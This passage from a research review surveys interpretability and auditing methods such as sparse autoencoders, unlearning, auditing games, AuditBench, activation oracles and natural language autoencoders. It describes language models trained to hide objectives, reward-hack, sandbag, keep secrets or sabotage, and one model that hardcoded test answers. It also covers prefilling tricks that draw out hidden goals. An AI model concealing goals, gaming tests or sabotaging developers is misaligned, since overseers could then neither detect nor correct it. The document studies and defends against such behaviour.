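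Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and didn't estimate how common such failures are. Their study shows that a latent with a convincing label and a successful demonstration may still not give reliable control, but it doesn't show that most latents are this unreliable.

### Editing facts and removing knowledge

Knowing where a model stores a fact seems like it should help an engineer change that fact, by showing which weights to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using causal tracing to locate facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the words for a fact's subject, then restores the original activations in one place at a time. When restoring a layer brought back the right answer, researchers had taken this as a sign that the layer stores the fact.

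Causal tracing results did not help identify which layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. In one variant of the task, they were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better. This may be because an edit to a later layer can add a new answer to the residual stream without changing the place that supplied the old one.

Later work suggests that some kinds of localisation are more useful. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues distinguished components that preserve a model's output from those that look up facts about a subject. Training only the lookup components produced edits that held up better when a question's format changed, were harder to reverse by retraining, and caused fewer side effects than the baselines. So the 2023 result counts against using causal tracing to choose where to edit, but not against using mechanisms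 in general.

SAEs offer a way to remove a whole subject instead of a single fact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tested this in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) with multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Setting the relevant latents to zero didn't work, so they had to make the values negative. In two small Gemma models, changing a single latent this way could cause wrong answers to some of the questions with little damage outside biology. But changing many latents to cover more topics had side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. Absorption could be one reason zeroing failed, because other latents may carry the same information.

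*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from intervening only when the latents indicate that the input concerns the forbidden subject. This avoids damage on unrelated inputs, but a jailbreak that hides the subject from detection may avoid the intervention. The knowledge also remains in the weights. PISCES, which Barez and colleagues discuss, instead edits the weights to remove the directions that represent a concept.

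### Explanation without control, and control without explanation

A description of a latent can be accurate even if steering with that latent fails. The "primary" latent did respond to the word "primary", although it didn't steer well. So evidence about what a latent responds to can't support a claim that suppressing it will make a model safe. A developer has to test the suppression itself, including its effects on unrelated tasks and its resistance to attack.

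The opposite mistake is to treat successful control as proof of an explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose a layer's first coordinate tracks a concept but has no effect on later layers. Its second coordinate is always zero in ordinary use, but changing it would affect later layers. The activation is (−1, 0) on one input and (1, 0) on another. Patching the direction (1, 1) from the second run into the first gives (0, 1), which changes the model's output through the normally unused second coordinate. The direction predicts the concept, and intervening on it changes the model's behaviour, so it could meet both parts of Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature without explaining how the model normally reaches its answer.

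Ronge and colleagues argue that safety work should prioritize reliably controlling a model's output over explaining its internals. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on trials without knowing every detail of how the drugs work. The comparison is fair for ordinary use, where developers can test an intervention on the kinds of request they expect, but weaker for deliberate attacks, because attackers look for inputs the tests left out.

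## Finding unknown behaviour in audited models

Classifiers and steering methods need a target, such as harmful requests or references to coffee. Someone auditing a new model may not know what to look for, and researchers most often defend examining a model's internals for this task. A model that conceals a goal could pass every behavioural test. Barez and colleagues consider standard behavioural safety measures too weak against such deception, but they think it is unclear whether current interpretability methods make up for that weakness.

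Researchers use auditing games to study how to find unknown behaviour in models. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group knows the behaviour, it can score the auditors and compare their tools. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also use its activations or weights.

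### Planted flaws in image models

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Trojans are flaws that make a network give a particular wrong label when an image contains a trigger. A smiley-face sticker produced the label "bullfrog", an elephant-skin texture "ice cream", and a real fork in the photograph "cicada".

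The first test gave 16 saliency methods an image that contained a sticker and measured how well each map matched the sticker's location. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, even though the test supplied an image containing the trigger sticker, which a real auditor would rarely have.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that generate images likely to produce the wrong answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for textures. Images generated to activate neurons inside the network were less helpful than images generated for the wrong answer itself. They suggest that a network recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that many neurons linked to the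 wrong answer have little to do with the trigger.

Even these results overstate how well the methods would work in a real audit. The methods started from the model's wrong answer, which a real auditor might not know, and the options always included the trigger. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

### Hidden objectives in language models

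Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar game with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained the model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers) and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or any other single tool, contributed, and the same people can't play again with different tools once they know the answer.

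Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models, which is a reason to look for other kinds of evidence.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* replaced the human teams in the hidden-objective game with AI agents, which made the game repeatable. The agents could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. According to an unofficial summary, one agent succeeded 13% of the time working alone and 42% of the time when its findings from many runs were pooled.

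### Models that keep secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use information while refusing to reveal it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another answered questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing. The third followed instructions written in base64 without disclosing what they were. The auditor was a smaller language model that saw a conversation and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret.

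The most effective tools were black-box. With prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another tool has the model write the user's next message, which may reveal the secret if the model learned to keep it only in the assistant's role. Both exceeded 90% on the gender and base64 secrets.

The white-box tools included SAEs and the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to show which words the model favours there. Both usually improved on reading the conversation alone, but by less than prefilling did. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same information from versions of the models that had not yet learned their secrets. That information gave almost no help, so the white-box tools were detecting something the models had gained from learning their secrets.

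White-box tools are at a disadvantage when the auditor asks for the secret directly, because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and its activations may then not contain it. For the secret word, all the tools were largely ineffective on direct questions.

White-box tools did much better on the secret word in an earlier draft of the study. The models in that draft were trained on a small set of conversations related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it. Cywiński and colleagues concluded that this made the tools look unrealistically good, so they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat data mixed in.

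The auditor also knew whether it was looking for a word, an instruction or a gender. This large hint makes the game closer to answering a known question than to finding a problem nobody has identified.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

AuditBench is a harder test because the auditor doesn't know what kind of behaviour to expect. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 made-up documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. One showed the model examples of concealment, while the other also penalised confessions. With one model for each combination, there were 56 in total.

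The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With 16 runs per model, each figure below comes from 896 runs, or several sets of 896 where a row combines tools:

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
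| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

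Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, outside any conversation. The helper model writes many varied prompts for a tool, runs them all and returns the results to the agent.

The other white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, steering towards confession, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in ordinary language. White-box tools helped only with models trained on documents and on examples of concealment, raising the average success rate from 40.2% without an extra tool to 46.9%. Honesty steering lowered this average, and the other four tools averaged about 51%. On models that had learned their behaviour from conversations but had the same concealment training, the success rate stayed at about 34%. On models whose training penalised confessions, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

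The black-box results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, probably because it resembles their training format. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. When training had also penalised those models for confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Prompting clearly outperformed interpretability on the easier models, but neither helped much on the hardest ones.

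### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed relevant evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used them, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often wrote an opening the audited model would probably have written anyway, which did not push the model to reveal anything new. The helper model mostly solved this problem by trying many different inputs automatically.

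Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to problems, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without an extra tool, and missed behaviours that ordinary questioning would have found.

The agent could also see good evidence and fail to understand it. One model hardcoded the answers to test cases when it couldn't solve a programming problem. The SAE latents active in this model included one described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This is a strong clue for someone who already suspects hardcoding, but anyone else could take it as a sign that the model knows about programming. The agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

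The comparison measures how well Claude Haiku 4.5 could use the tools, not how much information they contain. A more capable agent might choose better prompts and draw better conclusions from the same latents, so this gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Turning activations into sentences

An agent might find it easier to use a tool that describes activations in plain language. Pan and colleagues proposed training a language model to answer questions about another model's activations in *LatentQA* (2024). Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of training tasks. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and an early layer adds the activation vector v to each placeholder's own activation h:

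h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle then learns from about a million examples of tasks such as answering questions about a hidden system prompt or predicting the words before and after the point the activation came from.

On the models from Cywiński and colleagues, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool, and the base64 instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But prefilling had found more than 90% of the instructions.

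Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an activation oracle could reconstruct that text and answer correctly from it, as any language model could. The oracle would then add nothing to reading the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could recover information that wasn't in the prompt. They trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracles activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as the person's favourite food, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some of the information, but the open models themselves answered more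 than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. An auditor would do better to ask the models unless they were likely to lie.

The oracle also guesses often, because its training never taught it to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues list this among its main limitations.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a check to the training itself. Their method uses two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a written description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original. The researchers report the share of variance explained,

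1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the reconstructor always returns that average and 1 if it is perfect. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on text summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. This resembles an SAE that has to pass its information through sentences instead of latents.

A description can be false even when it allows good reconstruction. The two models could develop a code in which words don't have their usual meaning. The preliminary training and a penalty on drifting from ordinary language seem to prevent this, but false details remain. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might wrongly describe the text as mentioning a particular king. If the activation depends mainly on the dynasty, this error may barely worsen the reconstruction. The researchers found that themes were more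 reliable than details, and they trusted claims more when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

They also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations, which changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the description captured something the model uses, though the failures show that the description was incomplete or that part of the plan was stored elsewhere.

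Some descriptions can't be checked this directly, including those in which a model suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe the suspicion itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions varied as expected. Signs of suspicion were more common on tests than in real use, and rarer when the researchers made a test more realistic. Noqta (2026) gives rates of about 16% on tests involving destructive code, 26% on a coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. This supports using the method to compare situations, but a single description of suspicion could still be wrong.

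Natural language autoencoders also helped agents audit the model that Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden objective. According to Noqta, the agents found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. They could do this without the training data that had produced the objective, which earlier agents had needed. This is one of the best results for white-box auditing so far, although most investigations still failed.

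### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

Many of the comparisons in which SAEs do poorly concern concepts specified in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these results don't undermine the main use of SAEs, which is to discover concepts. Detection, steering and unlearning all start with a concept that has already been chosen. A discovered concept may be familiar, as long as the researcher didn't know that it was the answer.

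The main example is finding what makes people click on headlines. Researchers train an SAE on vector representations of the headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using standard topic-finding methods, and human raters found them more helpful. Other researchers applied SAEs to human ratings of chatbot responses and found that the raters often preferred toxic ones.

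Peng, Movva and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Once someone has proposed that surprise attracts clicks, a person or a language model can label the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. A poor latent therefore wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. In a deception monitor, an equally unreliable latent would cause missed lies and false alarms.

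This is a good argument about false hypotheses, but it doesn't cover missing ones. If the dictionary has no latent for a behaviour, or another latent has absorbed it, the behaviour won't be on the list of hypotheses to test. Someone studying headlines can accept this, because a few true findings are useful even if the list is incomplete, but a safety auditor usually wants to know whether anything serious was missed.

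The audits support a weaker version of the position. The best example for SAEs in AuditBench is a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It found it in eight with SAEs, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. So SAEs can reveal a behaviour the auditor had not thought of. But the agent found the same behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion with a helper. Across the benchmark, SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models.

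Part of the reason may be that headlines come with click counts. Researchers can search thousands of latents for those that predict clicks, but an auditor looking for unknown problems in a model has no similar measure. The SAE tool in AuditBench instead showed the agent the most active latents on 50 generic prompts. Such prompts may reveal little about a model that misbehaves only when it discusses legislation. Lamsiyah and colleagues also accept exploratory discovery as a use of SAEs separate from predicting a known target, but this doesn't establish that SAEs work better than other ways of exploring.

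Comparing a model before and after training gives the auditor something more specific to explain. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between the two versions' activations on the same prompt. The models had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. With the oracle, an auditing agent could usually identify the subject of the advice. Both the oracle and an earlier white-box method did slightly better than black-box approaches. An SAE could help with the same kind of comparison, but the experiment didn't include one.

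### How realistic planted behaviour is

Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that develops in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, and that this could make white-box tools look better than they are. A goal that emerged over months of varied training might be spread more widely. This is a practical concern, because in the study by Cywiński and colleagues, adding unrelated chat data was enough to remove a result that had favoured white-box tools. The planted behaviours also appeared often enough for researchers to confirm that the training had worked, while one that developed in ordinary training might appear only in rare circumstances.

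In other ways, the planted behaviours may be harder to find. The AuditBench models were specifically trained not to confess, and a developer would have no reason to train a real model this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested models that sabotaged Anthropic but were not trained to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This is encouraging for detecting dangerous behaviour that a model makes little effort to conceal, but five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

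The harmless models matter because real auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A tool that produces many plausible suspicions could therefore score well on AuditBench but be a burden in a real audit, where someone has to investigate each one. The benchmark could also underrate an agent, which may find a real flaw in the underlying model and get no credit because nobody planted it.

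Researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 investigated a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one case, descriptions produced by natural language autoencoders suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One possible cue was a mention of vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with champagne. In all five transcripts they examined, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it. The descriptions led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

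Here, looking inside the model helped to find the cause of a real fault, and the training data confirmed it. But the auditors already knew something was wrong, because the answers were plainly in the wrong language. A model with a well-hidden objective might show no visible symptom for them to investigate.
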